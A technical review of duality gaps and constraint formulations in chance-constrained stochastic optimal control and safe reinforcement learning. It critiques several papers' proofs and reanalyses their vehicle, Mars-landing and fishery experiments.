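In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter require the state to stay in the safe set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. They discount costs but not failures. If they discounted failures at γ = 0.95, a failure at step 100 would count for less than 0.6% as much as a failure at the start, and a policy could satisfy the constraint by failing late.

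An undiscounted limit on the total probability of failure may be impossible to meet. If every step carries a 0.1% risk whatever the agent does, 63% of runs fail within 1,000 steps and all of them fail eventually. The paper requires the probability of failing for the first time at step t to go to zero fast enough. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so they go to zero even in this example, and convergence to zero alone is not informative. To keep their sum, the total failure probability, below 1, the risk of failing at the next step, given that the run has been safe so far, must shrink fast enough for these risks to have a finite sum.

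Bounded disturbances can make this possible, since the controller may be able to keep the system in a region that no disturbance can push it out of. Cordiano and colleagues show that boundedness is not necessary. Suppose some policy keeps E‖xₜ‖² below cρᵗ‖x₀‖² with ρ < 1, and every unsafe state has ‖x‖² ≥ a. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of being unsafe at step t by cρᵗ‖x₀‖²/a, and summing over all steps bounds the probability of ever being unsafe by c‖x₀‖²/(a(1 − ρ)). With c = 1, ρ = 0.9, a = 1 and ‖x₀‖ = 0.1, this bound is 0.1. Unbounded noise that multiplies the state can satisfy the condition on E‖xₜ‖² because its effect shrinks as the state approaches the origin.

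The paper adds a variable ψₜ alongside the failure flag so that the constraint can be written as an expected sum. ψₜ is 1 only at the step where the run first fails. At most one ψₜ is 1 on any run, so F(π) = E[Σₜ ψₜ]. Another variable stores γᵗ, because the balance between reward and safety shifts over time. The penalty for failure is λ whenever it happens, but at γ = 0.95 a reward at step 45 is worth only about a tenth of the same reward at the start. The optimal policy therefore takes its risks early, other things being equal.

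### A zero gap from mixing

The agent may randomise and use its whole history, so it can imitate any mixture of policies. Let v(b) again be the best reward when the failure probability may be at most b. For two limits b₁ and b₂, the proof takes two sequences of policies that meet these limits and whose rewards approach v(b₁) and v(b₂). Mixing them pairwise averages both the rewards and the failure probabilities, so v is concave, and therefore continuous away from the edge of the feasible limits. In the paper's minimisation form, the perturbation function is convex and, at the actual limit, lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value there is no higher than any value it approaches from nearby limits. Together, these two properties give strong duality. Because the proof works with sequences, it does not need to assume that an optimal policy exists, unlike the proof by Paternain and colleagues.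 It also does not use the extra state variables, which are needed to solve the Lagrangian problem by dynamic programming.

The proof relies mostly on mixing, and the two-junction example still has a duality gap when the agent is deterministic. The proof also needs slack in the constraint, meaning that the problem must have a finite optimum for some tighter limit. The paper misstates this requirement, Slater's condition, as a finite optimum for some looser limit, which holds for any feasible problem with bounded costs.

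The difference matters when δ is the smallest attainable failure probability. In another invented example, an agent can stay at home, where it is safe and earns nothing, or it can earn 1 by choosing a number a between 0 and 1. If it chooses a, it has a fatal accident with probability a and otherwise ends at position a. Positions above 0 are safe, but 0 is not. With δ = 0 the agent must stay at home, so P = 0. For any positive δ it could earn 1 by choosing a small enough a, so every multiplier gives a bound of 1 and the gap is 1.

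If position 0 counts as safe, the agent can choose a = 0 and earn 1 without risk, and the gap disappears. This suggests that lower semicontinuity can also come from continuity conditions like those in the 2026 existence theorem of Schmid and colleagues: a compact action set, a closed safe set, continuous costs, and transition probabilities that vary continuously (in the weak sense) with state and action. Under such conditions, a sequence of policies has a limit policy that is at least as safe and as rewarding as the sequence's limiting values, so v cannot jump up just above the smallest feasible δ. The infinite-horizon paper makes similar assumptions, including a compact safe set. The gap in its problem should therefore be zero even without slack, although there may be no finite multiplier that attains the dual value.

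### A deterministic policy that may not exist

Cordiano and colleagues also claim that their algorithm, which raises λ when the failure probability exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise, converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible. This cannot be true in general, because no deterministic policy in the two-junction example is both optimal and feasible.

The proof goes wrong where it takes for granted that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge. In the example they keep switching between 0 and 1 as λ settles at its optimal value, and only their weighted average approaches 0.5. (Discounting changes that value but not the switching.)

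In the numerical test, a vehicle moves 0.8 units per step, with bounded noise, and must reach the origin without hitting a rectangular obstacle. The allowed failure probability is 0.1. Neural networks approximate the value of the Lagrangian problem for multipliers between 0 and 400. Starting behind the obstacle, the vehicle hit it in 4.5% of 200 runs of 30 steps, with an average discounted cost of 528.3. The comparison method, which replans at every step over a six-step horizon with 25 sampled disturbance sequences, hit the obstacle in 17% of runs, with a cost of 672.0. It took an average of 2.94 seconds per decision, compared with 0.01 seconds for the neural network method.

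Cordiano and colleagues attribute the lower cost to their vehicle taking the shortest path once it has hit the obstacle. That can't be the main reason, because even if 4.5% of runs had zero cost and the rest had a cost of 672, the average would still be about 642. The comparison method's fixed waypoint and ten-second computation limit probably matter more.

The safety results are mixed. The direct route crosses the obstacle, so the constraint binds. An exactly optimal policy would therefore fail in about 10% of runs, well above 4.5% even allowing for sampling error. Of the 185 starting points, each tested with 500 runs, 168 met the limit, 11 had failure rates between 10% and 20%, and 6 had rates between 20% and 71%. The test provides no independent value for the constrained optimum, so it does not measure the duality gap.

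### Continuous time

Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, consider a system that moves according to

dx = f(x, t) dt + G(x, t)u dt + Σ(x, t) dw,

where f is the motion without control, u is the control and w is Brownian motion, a continuous random disturbance. The safe set is a bounded open region. A run ends at the exit time T_e, which is either the moment the system first leaves this region or a fixed final time T. The problem is to minimise

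E[ h(x(T_e)) · 1(safe) + ∫ (½uᵀRu + q(x, t)) dt ]

subject to a failure probability of at most δ. The integral runs up to T_e, h and q are non-negative costs, and R is a positive definite matrix that sets the price of control effort. Since the run stops at failure, no flag is needed, and the Lagrangian simply charges λ for ending on the boundary of the safe set.

Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, a dissertation that covers the same problem, derives the zero gap from a general theorem about nonconvex optimisation. Stated for rewards, the theorem concerns maximising V(x) subject to F(x) ≤ δ and has four conditions:

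1. Some x satisfies F(x) < δ.
2. For every λ ≥ 0, some x maximises V(x) − λF(x).
3. All maximisers at the same λ have the same value of F, written F(λ).
4. F(λ) is continuous in λ.

Under the first condition, the bound g(λ) goes to infinity as λ increases, so it attains its minimum at some finite λ*. If F(λ*) were above δ, then by continuity F would still be above δ at a slightly larger λ, and g would be lower there, which is a contradiction. If F(λ*) were below δ and λ* were positive, a slightly smaller λ would give the same contradiction. So either F(λ*) = δ, or λ* = 0 and F(0) ≤ δ. In both cases the maximiser is feasible and its penalty term is zero, so its reward equals D. No feasible choice can have a reward above D, so the gap is zero.

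The theorem shows that a single unmixed policy solves the problem, which the mixing argument does not. But its conditions fail in the two-junction example, where F(λ) jumps from 1 to 0 at λ = 2 and never equals the limit of 0.5, although the gap is zero once the agent can mix. They also fail in any finite model with a real trade-off between reward and safety, because the hull of attainable pairs is a polygon and F jumps whenever λ passes the slope of one of its upper edges. Where the conditions hold, P equals D for every strictly feasible δ. D is a minimum of functions linear in δ, so the theorem also implies that v is concave there, which the mixing argument assumes from the start.

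### When the failure probability varies continuously

To apply the theorem, Patil assumes that for some constant ν > 0

ΣΣᵀ = νGR⁻¹Gᵀ.

This condition means that noise acts only in directions the controls can push, and that control effort is penalized less in noisier directions. A boat violates the condition if its motor pushes only forwards while random gusts push it sideways.

When the condition holds, a logarithmic change of variables turns the nonlinear equation for the optimal cost into a linear one. The solution is an average over random runs of the uncontrolled system, and for each λ there is exactly one optimal policy. These results establish the second and third conditions; the first is Slater's condition. Patil assumes the fourth, conjecturing that it holds under mild conditions and leaving the proof to future work.

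A formula elsewhere in the dissertation appears to supply that proof. Patil shows that the optimal policy at price λ reweights the paths of the uncontrolled system by exp(−S/ν), where S is the cost of the path without control effort but including the charge λ if it fails. Raising λ from zero therefore multiplies the weight of every failed path by the same factor, e^(−λ/ν), and leaves the safe paths alone. If the optimal policy at λ = 0 fails with probability F₀, then

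F(λ) = F₀ / (F₀ + (1 − F₀)e^(λ/ν)),

which is continuous. It also gives the multiplier directly. With F₀ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit holds exactly when e^(λ/ν) = 9, so λ* is about 2.2ν. The calculation treats the charge as jumping to λ exactly at the boundary. Patil smooths this jump where the equation needs it, which changes the formula slightly but should not affect continuity.

A mixing argument also gives a zero gap here, and it suggests that the condition on noise and control costs is stronger than necessary. Suppose one controller tosses a coin at the start to choose between two control rules. A second controller uses no coin and always applies the average of the two controls, weighted by how likely each rule is given the path so far. If there is noise in every direction the controls can push, the two controllers' paths have the same distribution. The failure probability is then the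 same, and the control cost is no greater because it is quadratic. So v is concave even without randomisation, and with Slater's condition the gap is zero. This sketch does not check whether the averaged control is regular enough to be admissible. The argument fails in discrete time, because a random choice between two pushes spreads the next state more widely than their average does.

If the sketch is right, the proportionality condition is needed for the sampling method and the explicit formula, but not for the zero gap. Patil regards it as a restriction on the duality result and hopes to remove it.

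### Tests on simulated vehicles

Patil tests the method on three simulated vehicles that must reach a target without hitting obstacles or an outer wall. The algorithm changes λ in proportion to F(λ) − δ and stops when the failure probability is within a set tolerance of the limit. For a robot with a two-dimensional state, Patil set the tolerance to 0.01 and solved the problem both on a 96 × 96 grid and by sampling 100,000 uncontrolled trajectories. Each method took about three updates of λ, at 20 seconds per update for the grid and 3 seconds for sampling. For the four-dimensional and five-dimensional vehicles, Patil used only sampling, with 10,000 trajectories. The four-dimensional vehicle took 4 updates of 2.9 seconds each, and the five-dimensional vehicle took 11 updates of 12 seconds each.

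The algorithm stopped, which is mild evidence that F(λ) is continuous, because it would run forever if F(λ) jumped across the limit by more than the tolerance. As in the infinite-horizon test, the optimum was not computed separately, so the gap cannot be measured against it.

The two-dimensional results also show a drawback of ending the run at failure. Running costs stop accumulating when the robot crashes, so crashing can give a lower total cost than continuing. At λ = 0.05, the optimal control pushed the robot towards the obstacle or the outer wall from most of the safe region. At λ = 0.13, it steered the robot hard away from the boundary and towards the target.

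## Replacing the probability of failure with an expected number of unsafe steps

The zero-gap results so far for safe-set constraints apply a Lagrange multiplier to the failure probability itself. Solving the resulting problem requires either adding a failure flag to the state or ending the run at failure. Many methods avoid both by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This is an ordinary expected cost, so standard algorithms work on the original state and the zero-gap theorem for expected costs applies. But the optimum of this substitute problem can lie far below that of the original, even when the substitute has zero duality gap.

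### Boole's inequality

Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Let M be the number of unsafe steps in a run. The run fails if M is at least 1, so

F = Pr(M ≥ 1) ≤ Σₖ Pr(sₖ ∉ A) = E[M].

Any policy with E[M] ≤ δ therefore also has F ≤ δ. The converse is false, because

E[M] = F · E[M | M ≥ 1].

The sum overstates the failure probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a failed run. The substitution is exact if every failed run has exactly one unsafe step. If failed runs average ten unsafe steps, the substitution in effect lowers the limit on F from δ to δ/10.

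In the two-junction example, each risky road earns 1 and adds one unsafe step, so V = E[M] for every policy, with or without memory. The agent can earn at most 0.5 under E[M] ≤ 0.5, but under the actual constraint F ≤ 0.5 it can earn up to 1 with a failure flag and 0.586 without one. The substitute problem's Lagrangian is V − λ(V − 0.5), which equals 0.5 for every policy at λ = 1. Its dual value is therefore 0.5 and its duality gap is zero, so the whole loss comes from changing the constraint. The substitute's dual value is not an upper bound on the original optimum, unlike the original problem's dual value.

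### Landing on Mars

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, apply the substitution to spacecraft, whose mission planners often state risk limits as probabilities. For example, the required probabilities of a safe landing for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity were 91% and 96%. Their algorithm adds a penalty of λ for every unsafe step, solves the resulting problem by dynamic programming, and adjusts λ with a root-finding method, typically in 10 to 30 rounds. On a map of real Martian terrain with four million positions per stage, it took about three minutes on average.

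Ono and colleagues say that the substitute problem has a duality gap in general unless it is convex. This is true for the deterministic policies they compute, but if the agent may randomise, the gap is zero under the usual conditions. Their algorithm returns a single policy that meets the limit, which can leave part of the allowed risk unused. For problems with one constraint, the root search in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) also produces two policies that are optimal at λ*, which can be combined into a mixture.

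One of the Mars landings has such a gap. The aim is to land where the rover has the shortest drive to its science targets, with a risk of at most 0.1%. As λ passes about 800, the best landing site jumps from one target to another and the risk drops from above the limit to 0.016%, so no multiplier gives 0.1%. The chosen policy is optimal for the Lagrangian at its multiplier, so its expected drive of 645 metres exceeds the dual bound by only the multiplier times the unused risk, which is 801 × 0.00084, or 0.67 metres. Boole's inequality probably adds nothing to this loss, because a run has at most one unsafe step if only the touchdown point has to be safe, as the set-up suggests.

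A path-planning test with 50 steps separates the two errors. Ono and colleagues allowed a 10% risk of failure and found a policy with an expected count of 0.0870, which failed in 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs. The difference between 10% and 8.70% comes from the restriction to a single deterministic policy and from the tolerance of the root search. Boole's inequality accounts for the remaining difference between 8.70% and 8.05%. With a 1% limit, the expected count was 0.0095 and the failure rate was 0.81%.

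They also give a theoretical reason to expect small errors. If failures at different steps are independent, E[M] exceeds F by an amount of order δ², at most 0.00005 for δ = 0.01. But independence is a strong assumption, since a vehicle inside a forbidden region at one step is often still there at the next. In the path-planning test, failed runs averaged only about 1.08 unsafe steps at the 10% limit, partly because penalizing every unsafe step favors policies that leave the forbidden region quickly.

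### What "almost zero" refers to

The substitution also helps in reinforcement learning, where the agent does not know the transition probabilities. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* adds a bonus for each safe state to the reward, so ordinary learning algorithms can handle the problem. For a run with steps 0 to N, it requires the average probability of being safe at a step to be at least 1 − δ/(N + 1). This is equivalent to E[M] ≤ δ, the limit that Ono and colleagues use. The constraint is feasible if some policy fails with probability at most δ/(N + 1), because a failed run has at most N + 1 unsafe steps.

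For discounted problems without a final step, the paper's limit amounts to

Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ ∉ A) ≤ γᵀδ,

where T is a time chosen by the designer. Every unsafe step up to T has a weight of at least γᵀ in this sum, so the probability of failing by time T is at most δ. After T there is no guarantee. The limit also tightens exponentially as T grows. With γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, a policy whose only risk is one unsafe state at the start of the run may enter that state with a probability of only about 4 in a million.

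The paper's claim that safe learning has "(almost) zero duality gap" refers to the substitute problem, whose gap is exactly zero under the conditions of the expected-cost theorem. The word "almost" refers to the additional error from parametrised policies such as neural networks. Neither result measures how far the substitute problem is from the original chance-constrained problem.

### How far the substitute can be from the original

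Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound this distance. Let w(b) be the best reward when the expected number of unsafe steps may be at most b. A failed run has between 1 and N + 1 unsafe steps, so

E[M] / (N + 1) ≤ F ≤ E[M].

Any policy with F ≤ δ therefore has E[M] ≤ (N + 1)δ, and the chance-constrained optimum P lies between two values of w:

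w(δ) ≤ P ≤ w((N + 1)δ).

Because w is concave, it rises between δ and (N + 1)δ by at most its slope at δ times Nδ. That slope is the substitute's optimal multiplier μ, the price of one expected unsafe step. Hence

P − w(δ) ≤ μNδ.

Chen and colleagues penalize the fraction of unsafe steps instead of their number, so their multiplier is λ̂ = (N + 1)μ. With this multiplier, the bound is λ̂δN/(N + 1), or about λ̂δ for long horizons. They conclude that the two problems approach each other as δ goes to zero, with the caveat that the multiplier depends on δ.

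The approximation λ̂δ depends on the horizon because λ̂ contains a factor of N + 1. Suppose we extend the two-junction example to 100 junctions and set the limit to δ = 0.01. With a failure flag, or with one random draw at the start, the agent can take every risky road on 1% of runs and none on the others, which earns 1 on average. The substitute allows an expected 0.01 risky roads, which earns 0.01 on average. If we count only the road choices as steps, then μ = 1, λ̂ = 100, and the bound is 100 × 0.01 × 99/100 = 0.99. This equals the loss of 1 − 0.01, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

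The theorem assumes that the parametrised class contains every memoryless policy; otherwise the bound includes an approximation error. It also relies on the substitute problem having no duality gap, which Chen and colleagues take from the theorem for discounted problems. That result carries over to a fixed horizon only if the policy may depend on the time step. Their policies depend only on the state, so the state would have to include the time step.

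The same inequalities bound the duality gap of the chance-constrained problem. For any multiplier, replacing F in the Lagrangian with the smaller quantity E[M]/(N + 1) never lowers the Lagrangian's value. The dual value D is therefore also at most w((N + 1)δ), and D − P is at most μNδ. This bound is useful only for agents that don't record past failures, because a flag recording them already closes the gap. For the memoryless agent at two junctions, the bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.414.

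### When the loss disappears

At δ = 0 the two constraints coincide, because a run that almost surely never fails has zero expected unsafe steps. For δ > 0, since w is concave, its slope μ at δ is at most its average slope between 0 and δ. So μδ ≤ w(δ) − w(0), and the loss is at most N(w(δ) − w(0)). For a fixed horizon, this bound goes to zero with δ, provided some policy never fails and w does not jump at zero. In a finite model μ stays bounded, so the loss shrinks at least in proportion to δ.

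The relative loss need not shrink as δ does. With 100 junctions, the best policy under the substitute constraint earns a hundredth of the optimal reward, however small δ is. Whether the absolute loss matters depends on how much of the total reward requires taking risks.

The argument does not apply if even the safest policy sometimes fails. Schmid and colleagues give an example with two policies of equal cost. The first becomes unsafe at the first of three steps with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe. The second becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. Their expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2, so a penalty of λ per unsafe step favours the second policy, which fails twice as often, and raising λ strengthens that preference. With a limit of 0.15, the first policy would satisfy the chance constraint, but neither would satisfy the same limit on the expected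 number of unsafe steps.

### Measured losses

In three simulations, Schmid and colleagues compare their flag method with one that penalises every unsafe step. The second method can lose reward because it optimises against a repeated penalty instead of a single one, and because it uses the expected number of unsafe steps instead of the failure probability to decide whether λ is high enough. Schmid and colleagues partly separate these effects by also running a hybrid, which keeps the repeated penalty but chooses λ by the failure probability.

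| Task | Probability of safety | Failure flag | Repeated penalty, actual failure probability | Repeated penalty, expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first map (cost) | 0.9 | 7260 | 7580 | not reported |
| Vehicle, second map (cost) | 0.6 | 4122 | not reported | 5822 |
| Vehicle, second map (cost) | 0.1 | 1522 | 3330 | 4113 |
| Fishery (catch) | 0.75 | 130.13 | 121.69 | infeasible |

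In the vehicle tasks, a vehicle moves at constant speed across a square region for 20 steps, with random disturbances, and each step incurs a cost equal to the vehicle's squared distance from the centre. Schmid and colleagues divided the region into 2,500 positions and allowed eight headings. On the first map, they tuned both methods to an actual safety probability of 0.9, which required a multiplier of 12,645 for the single penalty and 8,205 for the repeated one. The flag policy's average cost over 150 runs was about 4% lower. After entering the forbidden area, the flag policy continues through it, while the other policy leaves as fast as it can because every further step there is penalised. Since both policies are equally safe, this comparison measures only the effect of the repeated penalty.

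The second map puts the forbidden area in the middle, where the lowest-cost states are, so avoiding it raises the cost. With a required safety probability of 0.6, the method of Ono and colleagues had a 41% higher cost than the flag method. Part of that could be a duality gap in the substitute problem, since their method returns a single deterministic policy. With a required safety probability of 0.1, its cost was 2.7 times that of the flag method. Of the difference of 2,591, the repeated penalty accounts for 1,808 and the use of the expected count for the remaining 783. Few applications would accept a 90% chance of failure, but the case shows how loose the sum becomes. Once a policy's expected number of unsafe steps exceeds one, Boole's inequality gives only a negative lower bound on its probability of safety.

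The substitute fails in the fishery, which is a more realistic case. The task lasts 100 steps, and a stock that falls below the critical level of 13 units almost never recovers, so a collapse halfway through adds about 50 unsafe steps. To keep the expected count below 0.25, the probability of such a collapse would have to be below about 0.005. Schmid and colleagues report that the constraint is infeasible in this form, so they ran only the hybrid, whose catch was 6% lower than the flag method's.

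The repeated penalty also changes the timing of the stock's collapse. The hybrid policy protects the fish for most of the period, then deliberately fishes them out near the end, when few steps remain to be penalized. Penalizing every unsafe step therefore delays deliberate failure but does not remove the incentive for it.

Chen and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion but isolate the effect less well. In a navigation task with a horizon of 20 steps, they penalised either the failure probability or the fraction of unsafe steps, using a range of fixed weights. At the same level of safety, penalising the probability gave a higher average return, and the bound λ̂δN/(N + 1) shrank as the required safety rose. In a variant with a cruder policy class, the bound did not visibly shrink. They attribute this to the policy class, but the variant also had a horizon of 100 steps and one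 obstacle instead of five.

In a simulated lunar landing, the speed had to stay below a limit throughout the run with probability 0.95. Training on this probability gave safe runs 93.3% or 95.3% of the time, depending on the gradient estimator, while training on the expected fraction of unsafe steps gave 89.0%. An exact solution with E[M] ≤ δ would be safe at least 95% of the time, so the 89.0% must come from imperfect learning or a looser limit on the fraction, not from the conservatism of Boole's inequality.

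## Limits on the probability of exceeding a cost budget, and on peak cost

A safe-set constraint depends only on whether a run has ever been in an unsafe state. A limit on the probability of overspending, Pr(C > d) ≤ δ, also depends on how much the run has spent so far, which a failure flag does not record.

In another invented example, half of all runs begin with a toll of 1. The agent then chooses between the actions of the one-step example, A (reward 0, cost 0) and B (reward 1, cost 1). The budget is d = 1 and δ = 0.1, so a run overspends only if it includes both the toll and B. An agent that remembers the toll can play B on every toll-free run and on a fifth of the others, for an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Recording only whether a run has overspent doesn't help, because no run has overspent when the agent chooses. Without a record of the toll, the agent must play B with the same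 probability q on all runs. The limit requires 0.5q ≤ 0.1, so the expected reward is at most 0.2.

### Recording the cost so far

Let yₜ be the discounted cost incurred before step t. It starts at 0 and follows

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + γᵗcₜ.

After N steps, y_N equals the total cost C. Therefore

Pr(C > d) = E[1(y_N > d)],

which is an expected terminal cost, with a charge of 1 for ending over budget. Now write ρₜ(s, y, a) for the probability that at step t the state is s, the cost so far is y and the agent plays a. The expected reward is the sum of γᵗr(s, a)ρₜ(s, y, a) over all steps, states, cost levels and actions. The probability of overspending is the total final probability of the augmented states with y > d. Both are linear in ρ, and so are the flow equations.

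The concavity argument for expected costs then applies unchanged, with δ as the limit. In a finite model with a fixed horizon, y can take only finitely many values, so the problem is a finite linear programme and has no duality gap if it is feasible. In the toll example, the bound at multiplier λ is 0.5 + 0.5 max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.1λ. It is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals the optimum of 0.6.

An agent with full memory gains nothing from the extra variable y, since it can work out y from its history. In their 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues prove, for the accumulated operating cost, that a policy and its counterpart on the augmented state space visit the same states and actions with the same probabilities. The extra variable allows a memoryless policy on the augmented state space to do as well as any policy that uses the whole history.

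With discounting, the agent also needs to know the time, because the next cost has weight γᵗ. The agent can handle the constraint without the time by tracking the remaining budget in current units, b = (d − y)/γᵗ, which becomes (b − c)/γ after a cost c. But the best action at a given multiplier still depends on the time, as it did for infinite-horizon safe sets.

If costs are never negative, the accumulated cost y never falls, and any run that exceeds the budget d does so at a definite step. The budget constraint is then a safe-set constraint on the augmented process, with safe set y ≤ d. The mixing argument for infinite horizons still applies, so the gap is zero for randomised policies if the constraint has slack. The two-junction example becomes a budget problem if each risky road costs 1 and the budget is 0.5, so the memoryless agent's gap of 0.414 can also occur under a budget constraint.

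*A Convex Analytic Approach to Risk-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2015) uses an augmented state to pose the chance-constrained problem as a linear programme, which is in general infinite-dimensional. Their earlier paper, *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012), did not need the augmentation. It required the distribution of per-step rewards to be at least as good as a benchmark for every risk-averse decision maker. The ordinary occupancy measure determines this distribution, but not the distribution of total cost.

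*Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (Carpin, Chow and Pavone, 2016) gives a finite version by rounding the running cost to a grid. The probability of each final cost level is then a sum of augmented occupancy measures, so the linear programme represents the whole distribution of total cost, not just one tail probability.

### How large the augmented problem gets

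The linear programme is exact, but it may be very large. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study only feasibility, meaning whether any policy can keep the total cost within a budget B with at least a given probability. They assume that costs are non-negative integers and that every run eventually reaches a target state. Once a run exceeds B, its exact cost no longer matters, so each original state needs only about B copies. Standard linear programming then solves the problem in time polynomial in B.

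B can be very large compared with the description of the problem. A budget of one billion takes 30 binary digits to write down but requires about a billion copies of each state. Haase and Kiefer prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general. When the requirement on total cost may be any logical combination of budget limits, the problem is EXP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time and has no polynomial-time algorithm. For MDPs without cycles it is PSPACE-complete, which probably also rules out fast algorithms.

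Checking whether the cost stays within a single budget with a given probability is PP-hard even for a Markov chain, which offers no choice of action, and PP contains NP. The difficulty therefore does not come only from decisions. Haase and Kiefer proved this hardness for chains without cycles. These results concern how long it takes to solve a problem whose primal and dual values agree, so none of them depends on a duality gap. They matter less when costs can be measured in coarse units, such as hours in a travel plan.

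Discounted or real-valued costs cause a different problem, because over an infinite horizon the cost so far can take infinitely many values. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions* (Hau et al., 2023) lists work from 1995 onwards that adds a running total to the state, and notes that this gives the value function a continuous argument even if the original MDP is finite. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) reports that researchers consider the approach inefficient for this reason. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha et al., 2026) states that existing methods for discounted problems either discretise the continuous state or approximate the value function.

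Learning is also harder when the only penalty comes at the moment the budget is exceeded. Before that moment, the recursion for the probability of exceeding the budget averages the probabilities at the next step. Any constant satisfies this recursion, so the value has to be fixed at 1 for exhausted budgets and at 0 for budgets too large to exhaust. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* describes the same weaknesses, sparse rewards and degenerate solutions, in the usual state augmentation for CVaR.

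### Pricing the probability or the quantile

Limiting the quantile of C to d allows exactly the same policies as limiting Pr(C > d) to δ. The two constraints are also about equally hard to compute with, since Haase and Kiefer find the smallest sufficient budget by a binary search that solves the probability problem at each step. However, their duality gaps can differ greatly.

Take the one-step example with d = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. The agent plays B with probability q and overspends with the same probability, so P = 0.1. Pricing the probability gives the Lagrangian

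q − λ(q − 0.1).

At λ = 1 this equals 0.1 for every q, so D = 0.1 and the gap is zero.

The quantile is 0 if q ≤ 0.1 and 1 if q is larger. Pricing it gives

q − λ(quantile − 0.5).

Among the policies whose quantile is 0, the best is q = 0.1, with a value of 0.1 + 0.5λ. Among those whose quantile is 1, the best is q = 1, with a value of 1 − 0.5λ. The larger of these two values is smallest at λ = 0.9, where both equal 0.55. So D = 0.55 and the gap is 0.45, even though the agent may randomise and the policy that always plays A satisfies the constraint strictly.

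The multiplier on the probability depends on how much more reward the agent could earn with a larger δ, and mixing policies makes the optimal reward concave in δ. The multiplier on the quantile depends on how much more the agent could earn with a larger budget d and the same δ. In the example, the optimum stays at 0.1 until d reaches 1, where it jumps to 1. Mixing cannot smooth this jump. A fair draw between the policies q = 0.1 and q = 1 plays B with probability 0.55, so its quantile is 1, not the average of the two policies' quantiles, 0 and 1.

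Every budget d from 0 up to, but not including, 1 allows the same policies, yet the quantile gap is 0.9d, which is zero at d = 0 and close to 0.9 just below d = 1. A gap can also arise without a jump in the optimum. Rewriting q ≤ 0.1 as √q ≤ √0.1 and putting the multiplier on the square root makes the optimum a convex function of the limit and raises D to √0.1, or about 0.32. Someone who has to enforce a quantile limit should therefore hold d fixed and put the multiplier on the probability of exceeding it.

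### Learning without knowing the transition probabilities

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) uses a remaining-budget variable for a statistical purpose. The transition probabilities are unknown, but the agent can sample transitions from any state-action pair. It must find a policy whose discounted total cost exceeds d with probability at most δ, and there may be several such constraints. Estimating the risk of every candidate policy separately would waste samples, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

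They first make the problem finite. They ignore costs after a horizon H that is long enough for the remaining discounted cost to be negligible, lower the budget slightly to allow for it, and round the budget down and each cost up to a grid. Any policy that passes this rounded test therefore also satisfies the original constraint. The probability q(s, b, h) of exhausting the rounded budget b from state s at time h then obeys an ordinary backward recursion:

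q(s, b, h) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, h + 1),

where the sum runs over next states s′, a is the policy's action and b′ is the budget left after paying for it. At time H, q is 1 if the budget is exhausted and 0 otherwise.

To allow for sampling error, Lu and Yi replace the unknown transition probabilities at each step with the most dangerous ones consistent with the samples. This gives an upper bound on the risk, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate. One confidence set per state-action pair works for every budget level, time and policy, including policies the agent chooses after seeing the data.

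Their main theorem says that, with high probability, the returned policy satisfies the original chance constraints. Its return is within ε of the best policy that passes the rounded test with a safety margin ρ, plus any error in the planning step. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the usual cost of estimating returns and the second is the cost of certifying safety close to the limit. A matching lower bound shows that both are necessary. The theorem assumes a fixed bound on the number of possible successors of each state-action pair.

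Computation grows in proportion to the number of budget levels, though the sample requirement does not. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 and an ε that is not tiny, the theorem's settings give a grid width of about 0.00008 and a horizon of 1,407 steps, or about 180 million combinations of budget and time for each original state. Rounding can increase a run's total cost by as much as about 0.11, so a safe policy may fail the test if its cost often falls just under the budget.

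None of this relies on Lagrangian duality. Lu and Yi assume a planner that can find a near-optimal policy within a fixed finite class of deterministic policies, subject to the certified constraints, but do not claim that it runs in polynomial time. Replacing this planner with a multiplier method could introduce a duality gap, both because the policies are deterministic and because the planner evaluates reward and risk under different transition models. Ma and colleagues found that evaluating reward and risk under different models was enough to cause a gap in their robust problem.

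For randomised policies, Lu and Yi give a second algorithm, which follows estimated gradients of the reward and a quadratic penalty for constraint violations. It guarantees only that the expected KKT residual is small, meaning that the policy approximately satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. A policy can meet these conditions and still be far from the best one. The algorithm tests its final policy on fresh trajectories and returns no policy if the test fails.

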